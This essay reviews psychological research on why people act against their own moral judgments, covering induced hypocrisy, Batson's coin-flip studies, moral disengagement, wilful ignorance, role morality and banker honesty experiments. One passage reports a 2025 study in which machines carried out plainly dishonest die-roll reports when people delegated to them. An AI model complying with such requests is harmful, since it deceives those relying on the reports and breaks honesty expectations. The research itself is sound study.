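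*Induced hypocrisy* is a more elaborate kind of reminder. People speak or write in favour of a standard they already accept, then recall times when they failed to meet it. The procedure comes from research on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. In theory, they will change their conduct to relieve it.

In a classic experiment published by Jeff Stone and colleagues in 1994, the standard was using condoms. The participants were sexually active American students who thought they were helping to develop an AIDS-prevention programme for high schools. Some recorded a video speech on why people should always use condoms. Some of the speakers and some of the other students then recalled times when they hadn't used one. Afterwards, the experimenter paid the students and left them alone with a chance to buy cheap condoms.

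Of the students who both made the speech and recalled their failures, 83% bought condoms. The figure was 50% for those who only recalled failures, 33% for those who only made the speech, and 44% for those who did neither. We would expect this pattern if the students already held the judgment but had been keeping it apart from their own conduct. If the speech had worked by persuading them, students who only made the speech should have been more likely to buy condoms than those who did neither.

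Each group had only about 18 students, though, so the difference between 83% and 50% is six people. Students who bought condoms also may not have used them. And a student may think she should use condoms mainly to protect her own health. Her lapses would then show imprudence at least as much as a failure to act on a moral judgment.

*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies and found that the procedure strengthened people's intentions and changed their behaviour. Unlike Stone's experiment, the results suggest that recalling failures can be enough without the speech. This fits the idea of an idle judgment rather well, because someone who must first be told the standard may not have held it. Too few studies measured discomfort to show whether it drives the change.

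People might also change because they feel out of step with others. In *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, a study of discrimination, the procedure worked better when its first step covered both what people approve of and what they do. This suggests that some participants were responding to a social norm, which they could do without adopting the judgment themselves. Recalling a failure doesn't always lead to improvement. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) describe experiments in which people who had behaved badly sometimes made up for it and sometimes continued to behave badly.

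### The students who wouldn't pledge

Together, these experiments make it likely that some people have moral judgments they don't use until something prompts them. But a prompt often isn't enough. In the follow-up on meat, the teaching assistant ended each class by inviting students to pledge anonymously not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and then left the room. Of the 573 students who later answered the questionnaire, 248 said they had pledged, and about three quarters of those said they had kept the pledge.

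Of the students who agreed in the questionnaire that eating such meat is unethical, 185 said they had pledged and 111 said they hadn't. A few of the 111 may have made up their minds only after the class, or disliked pledges in general. The rest had just spent most of an hour discussing whether they should eat meat, and the pledge was to give it up for only one day. They almost certainly connected the judgment with the choice, so compartmentalisation is a poor explanation for their refusal. More likely, they thought eating the meat was only slightly wrong, or they knew they ought to give it up but didn't want to.

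## How do people act against their own judgment without feeling the conflict?

The students who wouldn't pledge had faced the question, but many people go against their own judgment with no sign of conflict. Psychologists have three main explanations. People may hold themselves to a laxer standard than everyone else, they may fail to apply a standard they do hold, or they may arrange the situation so that the standard seems not to apply. Only the second is compartmentalisation, and experimenters have found it hard to isolate.

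### Flipping a coin and ignoring it

In the 1990s the American psychologist Daniel Batson began asking people to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One was easy and earned a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, and the other was dull and earned nothing. Participants decided alone, and the experimenters told them that the stranger would never know anyone had made a choice. In the first experiment of *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), 16 of 20 people took the better task, although only one said afterwards that this was moral. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015), a philosopher's re-examination of the series, gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 ("not morally right") to 9 ("morally right"). People who took the better task rated their choice 4.4, and those who gave it away rated theirs 8.4.

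Batson then made it easy to be fair by telling 20 new participants that earlier ones had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and by handing each new participant a coin in a sealed plastic wrapper. Ten flipped the coin, and nine of them took the better task. A fair coin would favour nine or more people out of ten only about 1% of the time, so some of them almost certainly ignored or reinterpreted the result. If five of the ten lost the toss, four of those five took the better task anyway, the same proportion as in the group without a coin.

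Flipping a coin changed how people felt about their choice much more than it changed what they chose. People who flipped the coin and ended up with the better task rated their choice 7.11 on average, while those who took the better task without flipping rated theirs 3.56.

To stop participants from persuading themselves after the flip that heads meant them, Batson's team labelled one side of the coin as giving the better task to the participant and the other as giving it to the stranger. The results stayed the same. The researchers also watched secretly through a small opening to see who cheated. The cheats rated their choice 5.56, compared with 3.89 for people who had taken the better task without flipping. Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* (2002), therefore rejected the idea that the honest winners alone had raised the ratings. But 5.56 is barely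 above the middle of the scale, so the cheats don't seem to have convinced themselves that they had done right.

*Moral Hypocrisy* (Batson, Thompson and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes two ways someone could appear moral to herself here. She could misperceive what she did, or she could avoid comparing it with her standards. The coin's labels make the outcome hard to misperceive, so the researchers suspected that people were avoiding the comparison. They tested this by hanging a mirror in the room, since people in experiments from the 1970s had cheated less when a mirror made them more aware of themselves. With the mirror up, the suspicious run of lucky coin tosses disappeared. Of the people who didn't flip, 62% took the better task, compared with 90% in the original coin experiment.

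This is some of the best evidence for compartmentalisation. The temptation and the standard were the same with and without the mirror, so the difference may lie in whether people connected them. The mirror might also have made people feel watched, but another version of the experiment counts somewhat against this. When participants learned that the stranger would hear how they had divided the tasks, 80% flipped the coin, but just as many as before ended up with the better task. Worrying about someone else's opinion apparently made them try to look fair, whereas the mirror made them accept the coin's result. All these groups were small, though, and a few different choices could have changed the results considerably.

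Some people who flip a coin and cheat may know what they are doing. *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* reports four studies in which a total of 320 participants divided money. They were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide only if they could fudge the result. A person who agrees to a coin toss on that condition has probably thought about losing it. The participants who behaved hypocritically also tended to value conformity, as we would expect if they wanted to look good to others. If so, some of the people who stayed calm in Batson's experiments had never intended to be fair and so had no conflict to hide from themselves.

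### Was it wrong to take the better task?

Sie doubts that Batson's participants did anything wrong. She imagines two people who kneel at the same moment to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries, and both notice an expensive-looking bracelet on the ground. It would be awkward for one of them to just grab it, because the other clearly has an equal claim. But if one person is already kneeling and sees the bracelet before the other arrives, the first person has no obligation to share her luck. Offering to toss a coin for it would be kind, but most people wouldn't consider it a duty.

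Batson's participants are somewhere between these cases. By luck, they were the ones who got to choose, and they would never meet the other person. By asking about the fairest method, the experimenters suggested that both people had an equal claim. On Sie's account, labelling something "moral" can be enough to make people endorse a principle that they don't, and perhaps shouldn't, follow in everyday life.

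This fits the average rating of 4.4, which is only just below the middle of the scale. Many participants may have thought that sharing the chance would have been nicer, but not that they owed it to anyone. If so, the gap between judgment and conduct is smaller than it looks. But her argument doesn't explain why people would flip a coin and then ignore it, since anyone who thought they were entitled to the better task could just take it.

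In another version of the mirror experiment, the experimenters didn't mention fairness beforehand, and the suspicious luck with the coin partly returned. When asked what would have been most moral, four of about 15 people said giving yourself the better task, and another five said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks. Batson and colleagues think that people who couldn't avoid comparing themselves with a standard picked one that suited what they had done. But these participants hadn't heard that others thought a coin toss was fairest, so some may have sincerely held those views.

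### One rule for me

Batson's participants judged only their own choices, so his experiments don't show whether people are stricter with others. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested this with a similar division of tasks. One group took the easier task and rated how fairly they had acted, while another watched a stranger do the same and rated the stranger. According to Northeastern University's 2008 announcement of the study, the first group rated their own behaviour as significantly fairer than the second group rated the stranger's.

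Participants who had to keep a string of digits in mind while giving their ratings judged their own wrongs no more leniently than other people's. If people simply had a laxer standard for themselves, remembering digits shouldn't have made them stricter. Valdesolo and DeSteno concluded that people are just as sensitive to their own wrongs as to other people's, but then excuse themselves to relieve the discomfort, which takes mental effort.

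Sun and colleagues, whose memory task also removed the double standard, repeated the experiment with 208 students and varied their mood. Some students first looked at neutral pictures such as landscapes, and others at pictures of violence and frightening animals. The figures below show how much more acceptable the students then found their own misdeeds than other people's.

| Task | After neutral pictures | After unpleasant pictures |
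|---|---|---|
| Easy strings to remember | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Hard strings to remember | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| Tiring colour-naming task | 0.84 | 1.41 |

Having to remember difficult strings removed the double standard in students who had seen neutral pictures but increased it in those who had seen unpleasant ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that a bad mood encourages people to reason, and so to make excuses. But these students also had difficult strings to remember, so it's unclear how they had the mental capacity to spare. Either making excuses takes less effort than Valdesolo and DeSteno thought, or something else increased the double standard.

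In a third experiment, Sun and colleagues adapted Batson's division of tasks for a computer and told students to choose a fair method. Of 211 students, 157 chose a random draw, which the researchers had fixed so that it always gave them mathematics problems instead of a picture game. The researchers therefore knew that anyone who then claimed the picture game had cheated. Among students who had seen neutral pictures, fewer cheated if they had hard strings to remember. Cheating was more common overall among those who had seen unpleasant pictures, and the memory tasks made no significant difference in that group. The results after neutral pictures suggest that people also need spare attention to break a rule they have just agreed to, but the hard strings may only have left students too busy to bother switching.

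The colour-naming results deserve particular caution because they rely on the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that earlier effort can use up. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested this idea with 2,141 participants and found that a tiring task reduced later self-control by only 0.04 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily explain. A similar task therefore seems unlikely to have a large effect on moral judgment.

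The double standard has not always reappeared in larger studies. In *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) repeated with 610 participants an experiment that Valdesolo and DeSteno had run with 76. In the original, people were more forgiving of members of their own group, even when the groups were meaningless. In the replication, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants generally thought that members of the other group had divided the tasks as fairly as they themselves had. Only people who identified strongly with their new group favoured it. When the researchers used Democrats and Republicans, with 606 participants, people did judge the other party's members as less fair. This partisan double standard may come more from hostility towards opponents than from leniency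 towards oneself.

People sometimes judge their own behaviour more strictly than that of someone they love, which Weiss and Burgmer (2021) call moral hypercrisy. But *Seemingly Moral, But Isn't*, which reports three Chinese studies from 2026, found that people who cared more about being moral had higher standards in general but also a stronger double standard in their own favour. The stronger double standard disappeared when the researchers encouraged them to think about improving themselves. Whether people hold themselves to a laxer standard therefore seems to depend on whom they compare themselves with and what they want at the time, so it is a poor general explanation for the gap between judgment and conduct.

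### Blaming others and feeling guilty

Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, present evidence that many people who blame others for what they do themselves are uncomfortable. If they held a double standard, they should be comfortable, because they would think they had done nothing wrong. The 61 participants chose between earning more money and sparing a stranger electric shocks. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy it was for someone to take the money, without knowing that these were the same choices they had faced themselves.

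By the researchers' measure, 97% of participants showed some hypocritical blame. The measure multiplies the blame a person gives to each choice by the estimated probability that she would make it herself, then adds up the results. The 97% figure makes the hypocrisy look worse than it is, because someone who would take the money one time in ten and finds this mildly blameworthy already scores above zero. The differences between people are more informative. In an earlier analysis of the same data, people with higher scores reported more conflict and guilt when they made their choices. That suggests weakness of will in at least some of them, since they applied the standard to themselves and broke it anyway.

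The same participants could also earn money, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another stranger, by squeezing a handle at between 30% and 70% of their full strength. People with higher scores for hypocritical blame worked less often for the stranger, and squeezed less hard when they did, but they worked about as much for themselves as anyone else did. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues suggest that these people may hold genuine principles but dislike the effort of acting on them. Yet the difference was clearest when the work was easy and the reward was high. If effort were the main obstacle, we might have expected them to help at least when it was easy. They may just have cared less about what strangers gained, in which case they blamed others more strictly than their own concern for other people would justify.

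### A standard that doesn't reach the choice

The most direct recent claim that people fail to apply a standard they hold comes from a neuroscience paper, Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *Moral inconsistency is based on the vmPFC's insufficient representation across tasks* (*Cell Reports*, March 2026). The vmPFC, or ventromedial prefrontal cortex, is a region low in the front of the brain that helps combine considerations such as rewards and rules when people make decisions.

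*The neuroscience of hypocrisy points to a communication breakdown in the brain* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 58 people lay in a brain scanner while helping a learner identify a hidden number on a card. They could report the number honestly or lie, and lying paid more. They also watched someone else play and rated that person's decisions from extremely immoral to extremely moral. Profit strongly influenced their own choices, but their ratings of the other player depended on whether that player was honest.

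In people whose choices matched their judgments, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had similar patterns of activity in both tasks. In less consistent people, the patterns differed, and the region had weaker connections with areas that deal with rewards and moral rules when they made their own choices. Xiaochu Zhang, one of the researchers, says that inconsistent people are "not necessarily blind to their own moral principles" but fail to consider and apply them, which is very close to compartmentalisation.

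The brain data can't establish this, however. Someone who cares about honesty in both tasks will be thinking about honesty in both, so her brain activity should be similar. The similarity could then be a result of her consistency rather than its cause. A scan also can't show whether a liar forgot her standard, remembered it but wanted the money more, or thought it didn't apply to a card game. The direct way to find out is to ask her whether she felt torn or thought her lie was wrong. Dolan also mentions the possibility that some inconsistent people are simply opportunists who keep up high standards in public.

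To test whether the region causes consistency, Liu and colleagues recruited another 52 people. Half received electrical stimulation through the scalp, in which high-frequency currents cross deep in the brain and produce a slower rhythm there. The other half received a sham version. Reports of the result conflict. Nautilus' *Is This Where Morality Lives in the Brain* says stimulation made people more consistent. Dolan, AuntMinnie's *fMRI study links brain region to moral inconsistency* and the press release say it made them less consistent. They are probably right, because Nautilus also wrongly describes the technique as using a magnetic field.

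An increase in inconsistency suggests that the region matters but doesn't show how, because stimulation can strengthen or disrupt what a brain region does. The researchers could have explained either result, by saying that they had boosted the region if people became more consistent or disrupted it if they became less so. The result would support their account more strongly if they had a reason beforehand to expect disruption. The gap between judgment and conduct can also widen because people lie more or because they judge others more harshly, and only the extra lying would suggest that people were failing to apply a standard to themselves. With 26 people in each group, an experiment is likely to detect only effects of at least three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a subtle change in moral behaviour.

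Batson's mirror is a much cruder instrument than the brain scans, but it is more informative about compartmentalisation because it changed whether people attended to themselves without changing their moral standard.

### Eight excuses for one chicken

A person can also think about her standard as she chooses and feel no conflict, because she has found a reason why she isn't at fault. Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement and divided it into eight mechanisms, all of which can be applied to a single purchase.

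| Mechanism | What a shopper might think as she picks up a factory-farmed chicken |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | My children need the protein. |
| Euphemistic labelling | It's only poultry, and the plant "processes" it. |
| Advantageous comparison | At least I don't buy foie gras. |
| Displacing responsibility | The supermarket decides what to stock. |
| Diffusing responsibility | Millions of other people buy this too. |
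| Minimising the consequences | One chicken more or less changes nothing. |
| Dehumanising the victim | A chicken is too stupid to mind. |
| Blaming the victim | They'd peck each other to death if they had more room. |

Bandura's idea of dehumanising extends fairly easily to chickens, though the word is an odd fit. He had in mind people who think of their victims as lacking ordinary human feelings. The shopper similarly thinks of the chicken as lacking feelings that birds may well have.

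Each of these thoughts could be true. Her children may really need the protein, and economists and philosophers dispute whether one purchase affects how many birds a farm raises. If she would have believed the same thing about a product she didn't want to buy, the belief is simply her opinion, and she may be acting on her judgment. To show disengagement, researchers need evidence that people adopt such beliefs in order to excuse their conduct.

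In 2012, the psychologist Brock Bastian and colleagues studied the *meat paradox*, the fact that many people care about animals but eat them. In one experiment, meat eaters saw a picture of a cow and a picture of a sheep. They read that one animal would be moved to another paddock to graze, and that the other would go to the abattoir and become meat for supermarkets. They then rated each animal's mental capacities, such as the ability to feel fear or pleasure, and gave lower ratings to the animal bound for slaughter.

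An animal's destination has no bearing on what it can feel now, so people seem to be believing what is convenient. The finding has also held up better than many in this field. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and found a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.4 in the original. In another of Bastian's experiments, meat eaters who expected to taste beef or lamb in a few minutes lowered their estimate of the animal's mental capacities, while those who expected to eat apple did not.

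A shift of 0.3 standard deviations is too small to explain why most people are comfortable eating meat. It's roughly the difference between the average person and someone who rates animals' minds lower than 62% of people do. Denying that animals have minds probably works together with other excuses, and many people won't need it until something reminds them of the animal.

People can imagine an excuse when the facts don't provide one. In work summarised by the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Daniel Effron and colleagues describe how people compare what happened with an alternative that suits them. When researchers asked Americans how the pandemic would have gone if Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, many Republicans said "a whole lot better", while Democrats tended to say it would have been worse, and nobody could prove either group wrong. Similarly, a shopper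 can tell herself that the shop would have thrown the chicken away if she hadn't bought it. She then doesn't have to lower her standard or deny that the bird suffered.

### Not wanting to know

People can more easily believe an excuse about the facts if they haven't checked them. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang showed how this can work in an experiment published in 2007. Participants chose between taking $6 while a stranger got $1, and taking $5 while the stranger also got $5. When they could see all the amounts, 14 of 19 chose the even split.

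Other participants could see only their own payoffs, $6 or $5. The computer had decided at random whether the stranger's amounts were the same as before or swapped, in which case taking $6 would give the stranger $5. Participants could find out by clicking a button, at no cost, but 44% of them chose without clicking. Of the 16 people whose real options were the same as the first group's, only six chose the even split.

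Someone who doesn't click has a good defence of taking the $6. As far as she knows, the stranger is equally likely to get $1 or $5 whichever option she picks, an average of $3, so she gains a dollar at no expected cost to anyone. Her choice between the two options is compatible with a rule against hurting others for a small gain. If she did anything wrong, it was not clicking the button, and she may not have thought of that as a choice.

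Dana's experiment involved very few people, but later research found a similar, smaller effect. In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues combined 56 comparisons involving 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided information about how their choice would affect someone else. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when everyone received it, compared with a difference of about 36 points in Dana's experiment.

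Some of the people who don't look might have been selfish anyway, since Vu and colleagues found that people who chose to look were about 7 points more generous than people who were given the information without asking. Combining this with the other two figures gives a rough estimate of how much the ignorance itself matters. If 60% of people look and are 7 points more generous than average, the other 40% would have been about 10 points less generous than average had they known. But for the overall rate to fall by 15.6 points, their generosity must drop by a further 39 points when they don't look. The figures don't all come from the same comparisons, but the estimate suggests that many people who avoid the information would have acted generously if they'd had it.

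Some participants in these experiments don't look because they are in a hurry or not paying attention, so an unread page isn't always an excuse. Researchers also rarely ask participants what they think is right, as in most research on real choices. But someone who deliberately avoids a fact because it might oblige her to act has already connected her standard to her choice, if only dimly. Reminding her of the standard may therefore not be enough, because she also has to learn the fact.

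### Letting someone else fill in the details

People can also avoid knowing what they are asking others to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a 2025 *Nature* paper by Nils Köbis and colleagues, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. The basic task was to report die rolls, and higher reported numbers earned more money. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

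In some versions, people told a computer program how to report die rolls for them. When they had to write explicit rules, such as what to report if the die showed a two, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they only had to set a general goal on a scale between accuracy and profit, honesty fell to between 12% and 16%. Most people who wouldn't have said "report a six whatever I roll" were apparently willing to ask for profit without specifying how the program should get it.

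Setting a vague goal is the clearest experimental case of people arranging matters so that a standard seems not to apply. A person who sets such a goal has not lied or explicitly asked for a lie. She can also avoid imagining the false report, which may be enough to keep her judgment about lying from coming to mind. The vague goal therefore combines an excuse with something like compartmentalisation.

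Some participants may have been confused, though. "Profit" is an ordinary goal to give a program, and a person could choose it without realising that only false reports would increase her earnings. The vagueness that gives a dishonest person an excuse also makes an innocent misunderstanding more likely. It would be useful to know how many participants changed their instructions after seeing exactly what the program would report.

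The role of the machine is less clear. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they weren't consistently more willing to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person, though machines were far more likely to carry out plainly dishonest requests. So the opportunity to be vague may matter more than whether a machine or a person receives the instructions. A manager who tells her staff to hit a target and not to bother her with the details has much the same excuse as someone who gives a program vague instructions.

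### Famous findings that have weakened

Psychologists once thought two further explanations fit these results well. One was moral licensing, the idea that a good deed makes a person feel entitled to a bad one. In a well-known 2001 experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had just had a chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a man would suit a particular job better. It seemed that they had established their credentials and no longer worried that the choice would make them sexist.

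Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated this work as a registered report. FORRT's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the replication as failed, with "no support for a consistent moral credential effect". Estimates of the wider licensing effect have also shrunk. A 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies put it at 0.31 standard deviations. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, and estimated the effect at −0.05 or 0.18, depending on the method. It concludes that this bias has probably exaggerated both the evidence for licensing and the size of the effect.

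*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* suggests that licensing may still happen in front of an audience. But an effect that depends on being watched can't explain why someone feels comfortable alone. A shopper who gives to an animal shelter and then buys a factory-farmed chicken may feel fine about the chicken, but there is little reason to think the donation is why.

The other explanation was that people cheat because they aren't thinking about their standards, so almost any moral reminder will stop them. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported in 2008 that people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer number puzzles than people who had recalled books they read at school. Participants marked their own work, so this suggested that the reminder had reduced cheating. When 25 research groups repeated the experiment with a total of 5,786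 people, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 *more* puzzles in the main analysis, a difference that chance could easily explain. A related paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top, but the journal retracted it in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data.

Some reminders may still work despite these failures. Induced hypocrisy, which reminds people of a particular standard and how they broke it, has better support. A list of commandments is much less specific. Someone can recall "Thou shalt not steal" without connecting it to a few laboratory puzzles, just as a general attitude can fail to predict a particular act.

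The failures make Batson's mirror finding look less secure. A mirror is also a general prompt that gives no information about the choice, and his study had far fewer participants than the Ten Commandments replication. If the mirror made people obey a coin they would otherwise have ignored, the effect should reappear in a study of a few hundred participants that uses a labelled coin and secretly records how it lands.

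## Can a social role split a person's morality?

People have to find their own excuses in the laboratory, but at work they often have one already, because a job comes with its own duties and leaves other matters to somebody else. A woman who applies one standard as an accountant and another as a mother could go against her own principles every weekday without noticing.

### The man who scheduled the trains

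MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, imagines a railway official called J. Early in his career, J was mildly curious about what his trains carried, but his superiors told him to attend only to what belonged to his role, and he got into the habit of not knowing. Years later, his trains carried munitions and took Jews to extermination camps. When questioned afterwards, J said sincerely that he hadn't known, that it wasn't for someone in his position to know, and that he had done his duty.

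MacIntyre accepts that a role can require a person to ignore some things. An examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if that candidate is the most arrogant and winning will make him worse. But a clerk in a lost property office who knowingly returns a handgun to a dangerously paranoid owner can't defend himself by citing the office's rules. People are responsible for the standards they reason from as well as for their acts, and J never asked why his assigned duties should be his only ones.

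It is less clear whether J could have asked, because MacIntyre thinks moral agency needs certain social conditions. People have to see themselves as more than their roles. They also need people with whom they can test their judgments and who hold them accountable as human beings, not just as office-holders. He argues that modern societies make this difficult by giving each sphere of life its own norms about what is relevant. A company scientist must not lie to her chief executive, but must keep quiet when he exaggerates her results to keep customers and raise the share price. If she falsified the same results in a journal, other scientists would expel her from the profession. At a party, she can lie freely to seem interesting. She moves between these rules, often without noticing, and has no setting in which she can judge them all together with any practical effect.

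MacIntyre calls this arrangement compartmentalisation, but the term covers more than failing to apply a judgment one holds. The scientist may have a different judgment about deception in each setting and act on each one there. A researcher would then find a gap only by asking the scientist for her opinion in one setting and watching her in another.

MacIntyre holds people whom society has divided in this way partly responsible, calling them "co-authors" of their own division. Even a ticket-seller has to decide whether to do the job cheerfully or sullenly, carelessly or well. These questions naturally lead her to ask whether to go on doing the job like this at all, and it takes self-discipline to stop asking. She has to form that habit herself, even if other people supply the motive. MacIntyre considers J even more responsible, because he could stand back far enough to declare his way of life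 the best one and chose to go no further.

This argument is weakest on timing. J formed his habit of not asking when the trains carried pig-iron and cattle, which doesn't mean he agreed not to ask about deportations. We can blame him for his later ignorance only if something should have made him look again. A real scheduler would probably have had such prompts, like passenger trains that went out full and came back empty, but ignoring them looks more like ordinary wilful ignorance than a division in his morality.

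### One self or two

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1986) thought that some people divide themselves much more drastically. In *The Nazi Doctors*, he uses the term *doubling* for a process in which part of a person comes to act as an entire self. According to Lifton, a doctor at Auschwitz needed an "Auschwitz self" to function in a place so opposed to his earlier ethical standards. He also needed his prior self to keep thinking of himself as a humane physician, husband and father. The camp pressured every new doctor to adapt this way. Lifton still held the doctors responsible, though much of the doubling happened outside their awareness.

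The evidence for doubling is thin for such an ambitious idea. In *Medicalized Killing in Auschwitz*, Lifton (1982) drew on interviews with 28 former Nazi doctors, only five of whom had worked in camps. They were speaking more than 30 years after the war and had a strong motive to attribute any killing they had done to a separate self.

Some of the staff at Auschwitz also felt the conflict that doubling is supposed to prevent. The commandant, Rudolf Höss, said that noncommissioned officers who regularly helped select prisoners confided to him how hard they found the work, and Lifton notes that they went on doing it. That sounds more like weakness of will, or fear, than compartmentalisation. Lifton describes the chief doctor, Eduard Wirths, as deeply conflicted, but says that Josef Mengele's earlier self fitted easily into his Auschwitz self. If Mengele's ideology already approved of the killing,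 he may have had no moral judgment against it to compartmentalise.

Rozuel considers how more ordinary jobs affect the people who hold them. She borrows Carl Jung's idea of a *persona*, a mask that people wear to meet social expectations. A manager who mistakes the mask for her whole self loses touch with the values that would have made her object. Rozuel finds MacIntyre's picture of the divided self too negative because it describes only what such a person lacks. She thinks people can recover a whole self, and that doing so makes them more responsible. She also takes MacIntyre to mean that part of J did know about the trains, but MacIntyre says that J would be guilty even if he knew nothing.

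Rozuel's own interviews with 25 managers in France and Britain don't fit her account neatly. Amy, who works in direct marketing, says she would probably refuse to work for a lender that charges very high interest to people with poor credit. She then talks herself out of refusing, saying that she never sees the borrowers and that they should work harder anyway. Rozuel calls this compartmentalisation, but Amy has clearly connected her moral standard with her work, and her excuses are typical of moral disengagement.

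Before he lays someone off, Vincent, an engineering manager, takes time to be "quite conscious of pushing some thoughts out of the way". Rozuel says he doesn't compartmentalise, because he is careful about how he breaks the news and avoids Fridays and birthdays. But he does set his feelings aside, and this seems to do little harm because his concern for the employee still affects what he does. Rozuel also cites research suggesting that psychological compartmentalisation can help people cope with bad experiences. Whether compartmentalisation threatens the self may therefore depend on what a person shuts out and for how long.

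### Poker players and defence lawyers

The American writer Albert Carr denied that a person should have the same standards everywhere. In "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968, he compared business to poker. Poker players expect one another to bluff, so bluffing isn't the kind of lie that private morality condemns, though hiding an ace is still cheating. Carr thought an executive could likewise conceal his real position in a negotiation as long as he kept to the law and the rules of the game. On this view, an executive who bluffs at work but is scrupulously honest with his wife doesn't have a divided morality.

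The comparison is fair for two experienced negotiators, but much less so for a customer who buys a car with a fault the manufacturer has kept quiet about, since she never agreed to play. Keeping to the law isn't much of a safeguard either, since J's timetables presumably broke no law.

Defence lawyers provide a better argument for separate standards. Von Eschenbach (2023), in *Virtuous Leadership and The Separatist Thesis*, discusses the view that professionals can have duties that differ from other people's and even contradict them. A lawyer who believes that her client committed a robbery should still keep his secrets and look for holes in the evidence. If she didn't, defendants couldn't speak freely to their lawyers, and courts would convict more innocent people. But her role doesn't allow her to do everything that would help him, such as bribing a witness.

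The philosopher David Luban, in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), suggests checking each step of such a defence. The duty must require the act, the role must need the duty, the institution must need the role, and the institution must do enough good to justify what it requires. MacIntyre's examples suggest adding that the defence should still hold when all the facts are known. So one way to tell a role duty from an evasion might be to ask whether the person could explain to the people harmed, with all the facts disclosed, why someone in her position should set this consideration aside.

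The examiner passes the test, because even the losing candidates can see why marks should decide the prize. So does the lawyer, who can explain to the robbery victim why the accused needs a defender even if guilty. J fails as soon as anyone mentions who was on the trains, because his superiors' only reason for the rule was that curiosity would distract him. Carr's negotiator passes, unlike the car manufacturer.

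Some cases remain difficult, such as a lawyer who tries to make a truthful witness look like a liar. The test also applies to the duty, not the person. A lawyer might have an excellent justification but never have thought about it, because she has learned in her role not to. *Contrasting Role Morality and Professional Morality* warns that thinking in terms of roles may let people believe they can give up moral responsibility while acting in a role.

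### Bankers with coins

MacIntyre's own evidence that people change their standards with their roles is slight. In the 1970s he took part in a study of American power companies. Their executives gave somewhat different answers to much the same questions depending on whether they were thinking as executives, parents or citizens. As executives, they couldn't seriously consider cutting the overall use of electricity. They seemed unaware that their answers changed. MacIntyre gives no figures and calls the finding incidental.

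An experiment can isolate the effect of a role by giving everyone the same task and varying only which role they have in mind. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. About half, chosen at random, answered seven questions about their work, such as their function at the bank. The rest answered questions such as how much television they watched. All of them then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but the researchers paid out only if a person's total at least matched that of someone from an earlier trial.

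Nobody could tell whether any individual had lied, but honest reports should average about 50% wins. The bankers who had been thinking about television reported 51.6%, and those who had been thinking about work reported 58.2%. Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of the second group cheated. According to a University of Zurich summary, results from 80 employees of other banks didn't differ statistically.

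In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with 768 bankers in Asia Pacific and the Middle East and 514 people in other jobs. The table shows the percentage of tosses that people reported as wins in each study.

| Group | Not reminded of work | Reminded of work |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers, original study | 51.6% | 58.2% |
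| Bankers, Asia Pacific | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Bankers, Middle East | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Other professions, original study | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Other professions, Asia Pacific | 54.8% | 58.5% |
| Financial regulators, Middle East | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| Financial regulators, Europe | 52.6% | 52.2% |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant effect of the reminder. Even there, the bankers who were thinking about work claimed slightly fewer wins than people in other professions who were not thinking about work. The bankers thinking about television were the unusual group in the original study, because they were almost perfectly honest.

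*FORRT's Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, another entry in the catalogue of replications, lists the 2019 result as a failed replication, which is a little too strong. Among the new bankers, the reminder raised reported wins by about 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to 3.6. The original study found an increase of 6.6 points, but it had so few participants that the interval runs from about 0 to 13. The two results don't differ significantly. Combining them, with more weight on the larger study, gives an increase of about 2 points, which could still be due to chance.

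The banks that took part may also have been unusually well behaved. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* reports that the researchers approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed. Rahwan and colleagues expect that only banks with a sound culture were willing to take part. In the Middle East, the reminder may not have worked. A word puzzle was meant to test whether people were thinking about banking, but many completed "_ _ oker" as "cooker", a local word for a stove, instead of "broker".

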